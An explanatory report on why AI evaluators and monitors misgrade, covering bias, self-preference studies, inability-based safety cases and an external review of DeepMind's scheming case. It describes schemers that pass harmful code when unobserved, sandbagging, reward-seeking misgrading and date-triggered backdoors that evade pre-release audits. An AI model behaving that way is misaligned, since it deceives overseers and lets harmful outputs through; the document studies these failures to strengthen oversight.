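# How AI evaluators misgrade without strategic capability

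## AI evaluators and the ways their grades can be wrong

An AI evaluator, also called a judge or grader, is an AI model that gives a verdict, score or preference about other outputs or actions. Most evaluators today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the same model often writes answers in one setting and grades them in another. Developers use AI evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, while a model can read thousands of essays, programs or chat logs in an afternoon.

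An evaluator grades on behalf of its principals, who have a criterion in mind, such as whether an answer is true, a program runs, or an action harms nobody. The evaluator misgrades when its verdict differs from the one this criterion, correctly applied, would give. A capable enough model might misgrade deliberately because of what it expects the wrong verdict to bring about. Developers sometimes respond to this worry with an inability argument, the claim that the model lacks the skills such a plan would require. But an evaluator can also misgrade without any plan.

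### What an evaluator receives and returns

The evaluator's prompt contains the task, the material to grade and instructions that state the criterion (called a rubric if they are detailed). Sometimes it also contains a reference answer, which makes grading closer to matching the material against that answer than to judging it.

An AI evaluator usually gives its verdict in one of three forms. In a pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In scoring, it receives one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In a pass-or-fail check, it receives one answer, or one action that an AI agent is about to take on a computer, and returns "pass" or "fail".

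Each form of grade leaves out information. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether the better answer is any good. A score does, but only if a 7 means the same on the thousandth answer as on the first. A pass/fail grade doesn't show how close the case was to the line. Language models seem to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them, according to earlier research cited in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024).

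Developers also build one form of grade out of another. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether an AI agent can replicate recent machine-learning research from a paper's text, without the original code. According to Scale's *OpenAI’s PaperBench*, it covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, and its designers worked with the papers' authors to break the replications down into more than 8,000 separately gradable outcomes. AI judges grade each outcome, and these grades add up to a score with partial credit.

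### Where the verdicts go

People read benchmark scores like PaperBench's in tables, but they may never see the verdicts an evaluator gives during training. Understanding what those verdicts do requires an outline of how a language model acquires its behaviour.

An AI evaluator, like any other language model, is a very large set of numerical parameters that training adjusts in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the text's habits of tone and opinion along with facts and grammar. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, some written by people and the rest by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Each stage starts from the parameters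 the previous one produced, so a tendency from pretraining can survive into the finished model. Rewards depend only on outputs, so two different internal rules that produce the same answers on the training examples receive the same reward.

The reward in reinforcement learning may come from a person, an automatic test or an AI evaluator. When it comes from an AI evaluator, the evaluator's mistakes affect what the model learns. If the evaluator gives long answers an undeserved extra point, the model will tend to write long answers.

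AI grades are also used in safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports on a post in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warned that a badly built test can mislead a company about when to release a model and what protections to put around it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test that counts refusals, while giving no help to a person in crisis. This example is at the edge of this report's subject because the grader may have applied its criterion perfectly. The criterion itself was poor, and a better grader would not fix it.

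Developers also review AI agents' actions automatically, often before the actions take effect. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it took effect. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or something over 20,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. Where the reviewer is a model, each of these steps is a pass-or-fail verdict by an AI evaluator. The blocking rate alone is weak evidence about the monitor's quality, because a low rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of the misbehaviour.

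### A developer's models rate its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, and it relies unusually directly on AI evaluators. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages and found 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

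Anthropic's post on the index says that the company used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude models rated records of work in which Claude had taken a large part. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company's caveats included the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standardised methods.

The caveat matters for the headline number because separating AL3 from AL4 takes judgement, and around 64% of the work sits at AL3 (more than 90% is at AL3 or above, and 26% is at AL4). If a rater wrongly moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the share that Claude "leads" would rise by about six points. The rise since February is more reliable than the 26% figure itself, provided the ratings were biased equally in both months. Only a very large change in leniency could account for the whole jump from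 under 1% to 26%.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, has already used extensive non-public data to examine a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR reviewed the risk report, not the index, but the disagreement is a reason to want people with similar access to check the index too.

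### Random error and systematic error

Suppose that chatbots X and Y write answers that deserve 6.0 and 6.4 points out of 10, and that an evaluator makes random errors, grading each answer two points too high or two points too low with equal chance. After ten answers from each chatbot, it will fairly often put X ahead. After 10,000, the errors have mostly cancelled, so both averages are within a few hundredths of a point of the truth and Y leads.

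Now suppose an evaluator grades Y perfectly but adds one point to everything X writes. It puts X ahead by 7.0 to 6.4 whether it grades ten answers or ten million, and the extra data makes the wrong result look more certain. This is systematic error, in which the mistakes lean one way whenever some feature is present, in this case X's authorship.

A bias can be harmless for ranking chatbots but harmful for deciding whether to release them. Suppose two chatbots deserve scores of 6.0 and 6.4, and an evaluator adds a point to every answer, whichever chatbot wrote it. The chatbots get 7.0 and 7.4, so their ranking is still correct. But if the pass mark for release is 6.5, both pass when they should have failed.

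When an evaluator gives pass-or-fail verdicts, the type of error usually matters more than the number of errors. A false pass accepts something that fails the criterion, and a false fail rejects something that meets it. For example, suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions by an agent, 20 of which are harmful. It passes 2 of the harmful actions and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so 94.9% of its verdicts are right. A monitor that passed every action would stop none of the harmful ones, yet 98% of its verdicts would be right.

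### Checking an evaluator against reference labels

Counting false passes and false fails requires reference labels, which are verdicts that the checker treats as correct. These labels may come from tests (such as whether a program ran), from human graders or from models with no connection to the material. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends human experts as the standard for AI graders. Any of these sources can be wrong, and where careful humans disagree with each other, a mismatch between evaluator and label may mean the label is wrong.

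The simplest measure of a match is percent agreement, but as the monitor example shows, it can be high just because nearly all cases have the same label. Scott's π corrects for this. It is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the two graders together give "pass" and "fail". A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The monitor that passes everything gets a π of about −0.01, while the one that catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions gets 0.39, despite its lower percent agreement.

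Thakur and colleagues applied both measures to evaluators from 2023 and 2024. They chose an easy setting so that errors would come from the judges rather than from vague questions. Nine "exam-taker" models answered 400 trivia questions. Thirteen judges (eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules) marked each answer against a list of reference answers, and the language models had to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Humans supplied the reference labels. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three human graders' individual labels agreed with their majority vote at an average π of 0.96.

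The best AI judge, Llama-3 70B, reached a π of 0.88. Most judges did well on percent agreement, but some with agreement above 90% gave an exam-taker an overall mark more than 10 points away from the human mark. Mistral 7B, a small model with a π of only 0.66, still ranked the nine exam-takers almost exactly as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still gets the order of the class right.

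They also estimated whether each judge leaned toward passing or failing answers. In their model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>. In the remaining cases, it marks the answer correct with probability P<sub>+</sub>, whether or not it is. A P<sub>+</sub> of 0.5 would mean no lean, and anything higher means leniency. The chance of passing a wrong answer is then (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>, and the chance of failing a right answer is (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>). The last two columns below are calculated from the first two with these formulas.

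| Judge | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | False passes, per 100 wrong answers | False fails, per 100 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34 | under 1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6 | 26 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B were equally reliable by P<sub>c</sub> but biased to different degrees. Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, were much less reliable and biased in opposite directions, so they would also fail in opposite ways as safety monitors.

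The estimate is rough because real judges do not err by guessing at random with the same bias on every answer. Thakur and colleagues also counted the errors directly, and found that the judges whose grades were closest to the humans' tended to make more false fails than false passes. For Llama-3 70B, the two-number model could produce that result only if right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about nine to one.

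AI judges misgrade some kinds of answer more than others. The researchers hand-sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from one weak model and checked which ones the two leading judges caught. When an answer named a wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo caught the mistake 98% of the time. When the answer was incomplete, such as "Edward" where the question called for Edward VI, it caught 34%, and Llama-3 70B caught 23%. This error is systematic, since an exam-taker who habitually gave vague answers would gain marks from it on every test. Some judges made stranger mistakes. Llama-2 70B, for example, accepted a good number of dummy answers that said only "Sure".

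AI evaluators have become much better at finding mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of the errors in policy-evaluation papers AI verifiers detect. The first "reasoning" models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July one model, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%. A missed error is a false pass, so the best verifier now gives very few false passes on this task. But the 99% figure is for the benchmark's single-error pool, and the paper used a different model when it checked how many of the reported errors were real.

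Better detection removes the errors that come from overlooking flaws, but it does not necessarily remove bias. Three causes of misgrading can bias an evaluator's grades without the evaluator planning it. An evaluator may rate its own outputs, or outputs that resemble them, above their merit, which researchers call self-preference bias. It may have learned to reward a proxy criterion instead of quality, meaning a feature such as length or a confident tone that went along with good answers in training. Or it may have an inherited disposition, a tendency it picked up from its training data without anyone having trained for it.

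## What inability arguments rule out and what they leave open

Applied to an evaluator, the inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Deliberate misgrading against the principals requires strategic capability. The evaluator has to recognise its situation, foresee what a wrong verdict will bring about, and plan and conceal accordingly.
2. This evaluator lacks strategic capability.
3. Therefore, this evaluator does not deliberately misgrade against its principals.

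If an evaluator can't misgrade strategically, it follows that it doesn't, but it doesn't follow that its grades are trustworthy, which is what developers usually want to conclude. An evaluator that never misgrades on purpose could still misgrade every long answer it reads. To trust the grades, a developer also has to believe that no other source of misgrading matters for how the grades will be used, and the evaluator's lack of strategic capability doesn't support that belief.

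A model that can't plan a deception may also be unable to follow a long proof or notice a subtle bug, which would make it a worse grader. Among the four trivia judges in the table above, Llama-2 70B had the highest estimated rate of false passes, but it would be much easier to argue that Llama-2 70B can't scheme than that GPT-4 Turbo can't.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* that models too incompetent to think through a deception are surely not attempting one, so developers can use them to watch smarter models that might be. Arguments like this often appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a safety case can use into inability, control,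 trustworthiness and deference.

### Showing that a model lacks a capability

Developers usually support the premise that a model lacks a capability by testing the model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks this process into four steps. Testers identify the capabilities the harm would require, write tasks that measure them, run the model on the tasks, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

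An inability argument can fail in several ways. The testers may leave out a capability that matters, or write too few tasks for one they included. Their tasks may be too unlike the model's real work. They may also fail to get the model's best performance, either because they prompted it badly or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues note that when testers are measuring the capabilities that sandbagging requires, they can't rule it out by arguing that the model is incapable of it. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible performance on similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to underperform on purpose.

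The argument also gets harder to make as models improve. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the leading models were close to being capable of the reasoning that scheming requires, though only in a form that was easy to oversee. An inability argument is therefore more plausible today for a small or old evaluator than for one of the newest models.

### A bound on the harm from scheming

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming system is therefore misaligned, meaning its objectives differ from those its developers intended; covert, meaning it actively hides its objectives and capabilities from the people overseeing it; and strategic, meaning it carries out multi-step plans instead of merely reacting. An AI code reviewer that aims to get faulty code into production, and passes it only when nobody seems to be checking,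 would meet all three conditions. A reviewer that passes faulty code because the comments are tidy is neither covert nor strategic.

They then write the risk from scheming as a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme | AI can scheme) × P(AI causes an unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme)

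An inability argument tries to show that P(AI can scheme) is close to zero. The other two factors can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed P(AI can scheme). If a developer is right to be 99.9% sure that an evaluator can't scheme, the risk from its scheming is at most 0.1%, whatever its goals and access. This is a big advantage because the developer doesn't need to know the model's goals. Balesni and colleagues thought that arguments about a model's goals were too immature to be the main support for a safety case.

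But the formula covers only harm that comes from scheming. The total risk is at most the risk from scheming plus the risk from everything else. If everything else carries a 5% risk, reducing P(AI can scheme) from 0.1% to zero lowers the upper limit on the total from 5.1% to 5%.

The same reasoning applies to counts of wrong verdicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator grades 1,000 wrong answers and passes 130 of them, 10 on purpose and 120 for other reasons, such as overlooking the mistake or favouring the style. Now suppose the developers replace it with an evaluator that is identical except that it can't misgrade deliberately, and that their inability argument is perfect. False passes fall from 130 to 120, so 92% remain. The 120 is realistic for at least one older judge, since it matches the rate estimated above for Llama-3 70B, but the 10 isn't based on any measurement.

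Counting false passes may understate the value of an inability argument, because a scheming evaluator could choose the answers whose passing does the most damage. If 10 of 130 false passes are deliberate, and each does 12 times as much harm as an ordinary one, a perfect inability argument rules out half the total harm. If each does 100 times as much, it rules out 89%. So inability arguments are most useful when one well-chosen false pass could be disastrous, as when a monitor approves an agent's commands on an important server, and much less useful when the harm comes from thousands of ordinary verdicts.

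### Misaligned evaluators that don't scheme

Some of the 120 could come from an evaluator with the wrong goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) contrasts schemers with three other classes of model that training might produce. He uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. For an evaluator, an episode might be a single verdict. The examples in the last column below, which apply his classes to evaluators, are not his.

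| Class | What it pursues | How such an evaluator could misgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Schemer | Power later on, which it seeks by getting high reward now | Passes a harmful program when it expects nobody to check |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | Gives whichever verdict it expects to earn reward, right or wrong |
| Training saint | Exactly what the training process rewards | Copies the mistakes of hurried human graders, because training rewarded agreement with them |
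| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Some other goal that also earned reward in training | Passes answers with many citations, because the good answers in training had them |

Carlsmith writes that all of these classes can be misaligned and dangerous. In his account, a schemer must understand that it is a model in a training process and what that process rewards (situational awareness), care about what happens after the episode ends, and believe that getting high reward now will bring more power to itself or to other AIs. A model that lacks any of these isn't a schemer, but lacking one doesn't change its goal. An evaluator that favors citations can lack all three and still pass a well-referenced false answer.

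A reward-on-the-episode seeker misgrades deliberately if it passes a wrong answer because it expects the pass to earn reward. This takes some awareness of the training process, but no long-term plan and perhaps no concealment. So a developer making an inability argument can't rule out this kind of misgrading by showing only that the evaluator can't make long-term plans. The developer would also have to show that the evaluator doesn't know what earns reward.

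Carlsmith considers schemers the scariest class of model because he expects them to try hardest to stop humans from discovering that they are misaligned, and to be the most likely to undermine human attempts to control later AI systems. Ruling them out is therefore valuable even if the other classes remain. He limits his discussion to goal-directed AIs, which make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Evaluators may not fit that description, and a model without goals in this sense can still prefer long answers.

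The word "schemer" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes AIs that game their training in order to gain power later, which is Carlsmith's sense, from AIs that at some point take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. Balesni and colleagues deliberately use a broad definition that includes scheming that first arises in deployment. A developer who shows that an evaluator couldn't have schemed during training therefore hasn't ruled out scheming in deployment, where the evaluator may have tools, a memory and much more information about its surroundings.

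### Whether the verdict would change under audit

It can be hard to tell from verdicts alone whether misgrading is deliberate. It helps to ask whether the verdict would change if the evaluator expected it to be audited and nothing else changed. A strategic misgrader chooses a wrong verdict for its effects, but an auditor could reverse the verdict and start to distrust the evaluator. The misgrader therefore has a reason to grade correctly when it expects an audit, whereas a bias gives an evaluator no such reason.

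Suppose training has left an evaluator with a habit of adding a point to every answer from one company's chatbot. If the evaluator comes from the same company, its grades will look like collusion, but it would add the point whether or not it expected an audit. The habit requires no strategic capability, so an inability argument doesn't rule it out. Self-attribution bias, where an evaluator rates an action as safer because the conversation implies that it took the action itself, can also look like collusion.

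A fixed trigger is different because someone may have planned it. Suppose an attacker tampers with an evaluator's training so that it passes any program containing a particular comment. The evaluator needn't understand the attacker's plan, and its verdict would not change if it expected an audit. Balesni and colleagues cite a broadly similar experiment by Hubinger and others, who fine-tuned a "sleeper agent" model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions.

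An evaluator's verdicts might still differ when it is actually audited. If a date after its release triggers the false passes, every check before release will find correct verdicts, and the false passes will begin once the checks are over. From the outside, this looks the same as an evaluator that behaves well only while people are watching. Auditors therefore have to ask what the evaluator expects, and comparing audited with unaudited verdicts isn't enough to answer that.

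Balesni and colleagues do not count sleeper agents as scheming, but they think a comprehensive safety case should still address them. They suggest three kinds of support, none of which is an argument that the model can't scheme. Developers could show that strict security kept poisoned data out of training, that the model couldn't cause harm even if its training data had been poisoned, or that control measures would catch the harmful behaviour.

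Kind-hearted leniency is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a student's essay fails the rubric, but a note at the top mentions a sick parent, and the evaluator passes the essay. The note may simply have raised the score, as a confident tone might. That would be a bias, and it would persist under audit. But an evaluator that reasons in writing before it grades might write that failing would crush the student, and pass the essay for that reason. This is deliberate misgrading, since the evaluator chooses the wrong verdict for its effect. It may not be covert, however, because the evaluator might give an auditor the same verdict and explanation.

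If an evaluator's verdict would stay the same under audit, this is evidence that it isn't misgrading covertly, but it could still be misgrading on purpose. For example, an evaluator might openly pass a failing essay because it foresees that a fail would upset the student, which a fairly weak model could do. This is why the inability argument has to be about misgrading "against the principals". If it were about all deliberate misgrading, its premise that such misgrading requires strategic capability would be false. The narrower premise is more plausible, but the argument then no longer rules out open leniency. A school that wants essays graded to the rubric would object to the leniency whether it was a bias or a choice.

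A tester could try out the audit question by telling an evaluator, in a random half of the prompts, that a person will check its verdict. The results would need careful interpretation, because an evaluator with no hidden aims might become more careful and grade more strictly when told of a check, while a capable schemer might show no change. Balesni and colleagues discuss why such a schemer might behave well in a test. It might recognise the test, decide that the opportunity isn't worth the risk, or misbehave so rarely, perhaps once in 10,000 opportunities, that the testers miss it. These explanations all require strategic capability, so a tester who already has a sound inability argument can set them aside and look for biases and triggers.

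### An external review of a real inability case

Google DeepMind published an inability argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using a method from industries such as aviation in which reviewers search systematically for unanswered doubts. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

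According to the reviewers, the case combines a theory of harm with test evidence. The theory is that a misaligned AI deployed inside the company would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm. The test evidence is that the model lacks at least one of these. The theory of harm plays the same role as the extra premise about other sources of misgrading. If it held for every kind of failure, a model lacking either ability also couldn't cause severe harm through bias or carelessness.

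The reviewers found two counterexamples among ordinary accidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. The reviewers attribute the harm to access to a privileged operational pathway and the failure of ordinary controls.

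The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital's loss, which falls short of severe harm as the reviewers define it (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident). A fair objection is that both accidents were human errors, while the theory is about misaligned AI. But DeepMind required so much stealth because it assumed that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage is evidence against that.

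The reviewers also worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and in several of their scenarios stealth and situational awareness were helpful but unnecessary. In one, an engineer lets a coding assistant work on systems close to live services. The assistant submits a change with a plausible summary, the automatic checks pass, and a code reviewer approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The change later brings down cloud services for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The reviewers judged this scenario moderately plausible unless the company adds further safeguards, and wrote, "Mundane unreliability rather than misalignment could cause severe harm." If the code reviewer were an AI evaluator, a single false pass would lead to the same outage.

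The reviewers also objected to the wording of the conclusion. DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but its arguments mostly addressed severe harm through scheming. Taken literally, the claim also covers misuse, goals that generalised wrongly, and failures that many copies of a model share. One of the papers DeepMind cited for the importance of situational awareness also discusses alignment failures that don't require it. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind narrow the claim or add arguments about the other pathways.

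The test evidence was weak too. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks were variations on one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish without changing a configuration file. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in deployment. The model was mostly tested by itself, whereas a deployed system can get information about its situation from its prompt, memory and tools. The case was also meant to hold only for Gemini's immediate successors within four months, and the reviewers pointed out that developers are trying to improve many of the capabilities whose absence it relied on.

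The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, and their ratings of the evidence are qualitative judgements. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. If it was research, some of their complaints about missing engineering documents are less serious, but the counterexample and the overbroad claim are problems either way.

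Some of the same researchers later treated DeepMind's case as a possible component of a safety case for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded that companies buying frontier AI would benefit from component cases like this to use in control arguments about their own safeguards. Developers do not currently provide them with such cases.

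### The defence that nobody claimed more

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that proponents said the arguments were about scheming, so it is unfair to blame them for leaving bias in place. The proponents' own writing mostly supports this. One commenter, citing an example from another post, doubted that a model must be able to reason about its own alignment to be misaligned. Shlegeris answered that the example wasn't deceptive alignment, because the organisms in it weren't explicitly using a model of the world to choose actions that would cause the bad outcome. He said that such AIs "might still be a problem" but that people should think about them somewhat separately, because they pose risk through somewhat different mechanisms. He added that deceptively aligned AI, his term for roughly what Carlsmith calls a schemer, probably made up less than half of his estimate of the probability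 of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith writes that scheming is far from the only concern of its kind. Balesni and colleagues explicitly assume that a model incapable of scheming reasoning won't cause the harms they are worried about, and they give an example in which the assumption would fail.

DeepMind's case is different because its main claim did go further, which the reviewers understood to be intentional. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This reason is relevant but separate from the model's inability to scheme, and the reviewers found that DeepMind gave no evidence that the oversight was effective. Defending the claim would therefore require testing whether the oversight works.

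The reply also doesn't help people who use the argument to justify relying on an evaluator's grades. In Shlegeris's proposal, a "trusted" model is one that developers don't suspect of deceiving them. A team choosing a monitor could easily take the word to mean that the monitor's verdicts are reliable. Shlegeris himself warns that a smarter model might write catastrophic commands that the trusted model misses. A harmful command does the same damage whether the monitor passed it deliberately or failed to understand it.

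A better defence is that ruling out deliberate misgrading makes ordinary tests of an evaluator more informative, because the evaluator isn't adjusting its verdicts to pass them. That helps, but someone still has to run the tests, and they will catch some errors more easily than others. A bias toward one company's chatbot should show up in a few hundred graded answers if the testers compare the grades with good reference labels. But misgrading triggered by one unusual phrase could go undetected through millions of tests if the phrase never appears in them.

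## How much evaluators favour their own outputs

A model's bias toward itself is the easiest bias of this kind to study, because researchers can have one model both write answers and grade them. In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this self-enhancement bias, a term from research on social cognition. They compared the win rates that six models got from AI judges and from humans. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges also favoured other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the data were too limited and the differences too small to determine whether the bias existed.

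A model that usually prefers its own answers may be judging correctly. Suppose a strong chatbot writes the better answer in 80 of 100 comparisons with a weak one. A perfect judge would pick the strong chatbot's answer 80 times, even if the judge were the same model as the strong chatbot. To show bias, researchers have to know which answer was better.

### Questions with known answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short programming exercises. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges can favour whichever comes first.

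Models that were better at a task voted for their own answers more often, but they were also better judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy at answering and its accuracy at judging ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did especially well on the maths problems. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen picked its own, it was right about 97% of the time.

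When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it picked its own in 86% of cases in maths and 73% on the factual questions. Models that were better at the task generally did this more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and they worry that strong evaluators could dismiss better answers from other models.

A model can pick its own wrong answer without favouring its own work, because it may well make the same mistake while checking a problem as it made while solving it. A student who believes that 7 × 8 = 54 will mark her own answer of 54 as correct, but she'll also mark a classmate's 54 as correct. The problems a strong model gets wrong are also mostly hard ones, on which any judge is least reliable.

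### Scores against a reference panel

Many evaluation tasks have no checkable answer. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a reference panel. Its DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those same answers. A positive score means that the judge rates its own answers more highly than the panel does.

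Subtracting the reference can change the conclusion. In comparisons between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model of similar size, Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%. The reference panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points. Without the reference, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%.

To check the panel, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare two Llama models' answers to 100 instructions. People gave the larger model a win rate of 63% and the panel gave it 66%, but the two picked the same winner in only 74 of the 100 cases. The panel's overall win rates are therefore more trustworthy than its individual judgments.

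Small models had the largest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points with 14 billion. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, did not consistently score lower. Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.6 points, while two reasoning models built from it scored 4.8 and 0.6. Chen, Wang and colleagues recommended using larger models as judges.

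However, a judge can get a large DBG score without favouring itself. A judge that tosses a coin gives its own answers a win rate of 50% whatever they deserve, so if they deserve 8%, its DBG score is 42 points. The smallest Qwen model scored almost exactly that. A model that small will rarely write a better answer than Llama-3.1-70B, and it may also be unable to tell which answer is better.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

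Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate favouritism from poor judging. They took the probability that a judge votes for each of two answers, averaged over both orders of presentation. The self-preference rate is the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer. Bias is the self-preference rate minus the true win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer was better.

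Call the true win rate W, the average vote for itself when its answer is better R, and the average vote for itself when its answer is worse U. Then

Self-preference rate = W × R + (1 − W) × U

Bias = (1 − W) × U − W × (1 − R)

The first term of the bias is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives its own outputs when they should have lost. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it fails to give them when they should have won.

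Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 60% of the time, and it votes for itself with probability 0.9 when it deserves to win and 0.4 when it doesn't. Its self-preference rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so its bias is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. That is the 0.16 it gains by voting for itself when it deserves to lose, minus the 0.06 it loses by voting against itself when it deserves to win.

The two terms can offset each other. If the same judge voted for its better answers with probability 0.75, its unrecognised merit would be 0.15 and its bias only 0.01. It would look nearly fair while giving itself as many undeserved votes as before. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on U, the judge's vote for itself when it should lose, rather than the total bias.

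But a poor judge will have a high U even if it doesn't favour itself, so they added a control. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, they found another model whose answer also lost to that opponent's. They replaced the judge's answer with this one and had the judge vote again, so that neither answer was its own. Only the extra votes the judge gave its own losing answers, compared with the replacements, could be favouritism.

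If the judge in the example votes for another model's equally wrong answer at a rate of 0.35, its excess preference for its own wrong answer is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. Its answer is worse in 40% of comparisons, so this excess adds 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 to its overall self-preference rate. The judge would have given the other 0.14 of the unearned credit to another model's equally wrong answers too.

### What the swap control left

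Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, including those of both Chen teams. The reruns covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Excluding the two news-summary datasets, the team reported results for 50 combinations of a judge and a dataset. On average, judges gave about 39% of their vote to their own losing answers, only about 5 percentage points more than they gave to other models' losing answers. About half of the original results were no longer statistically significant.

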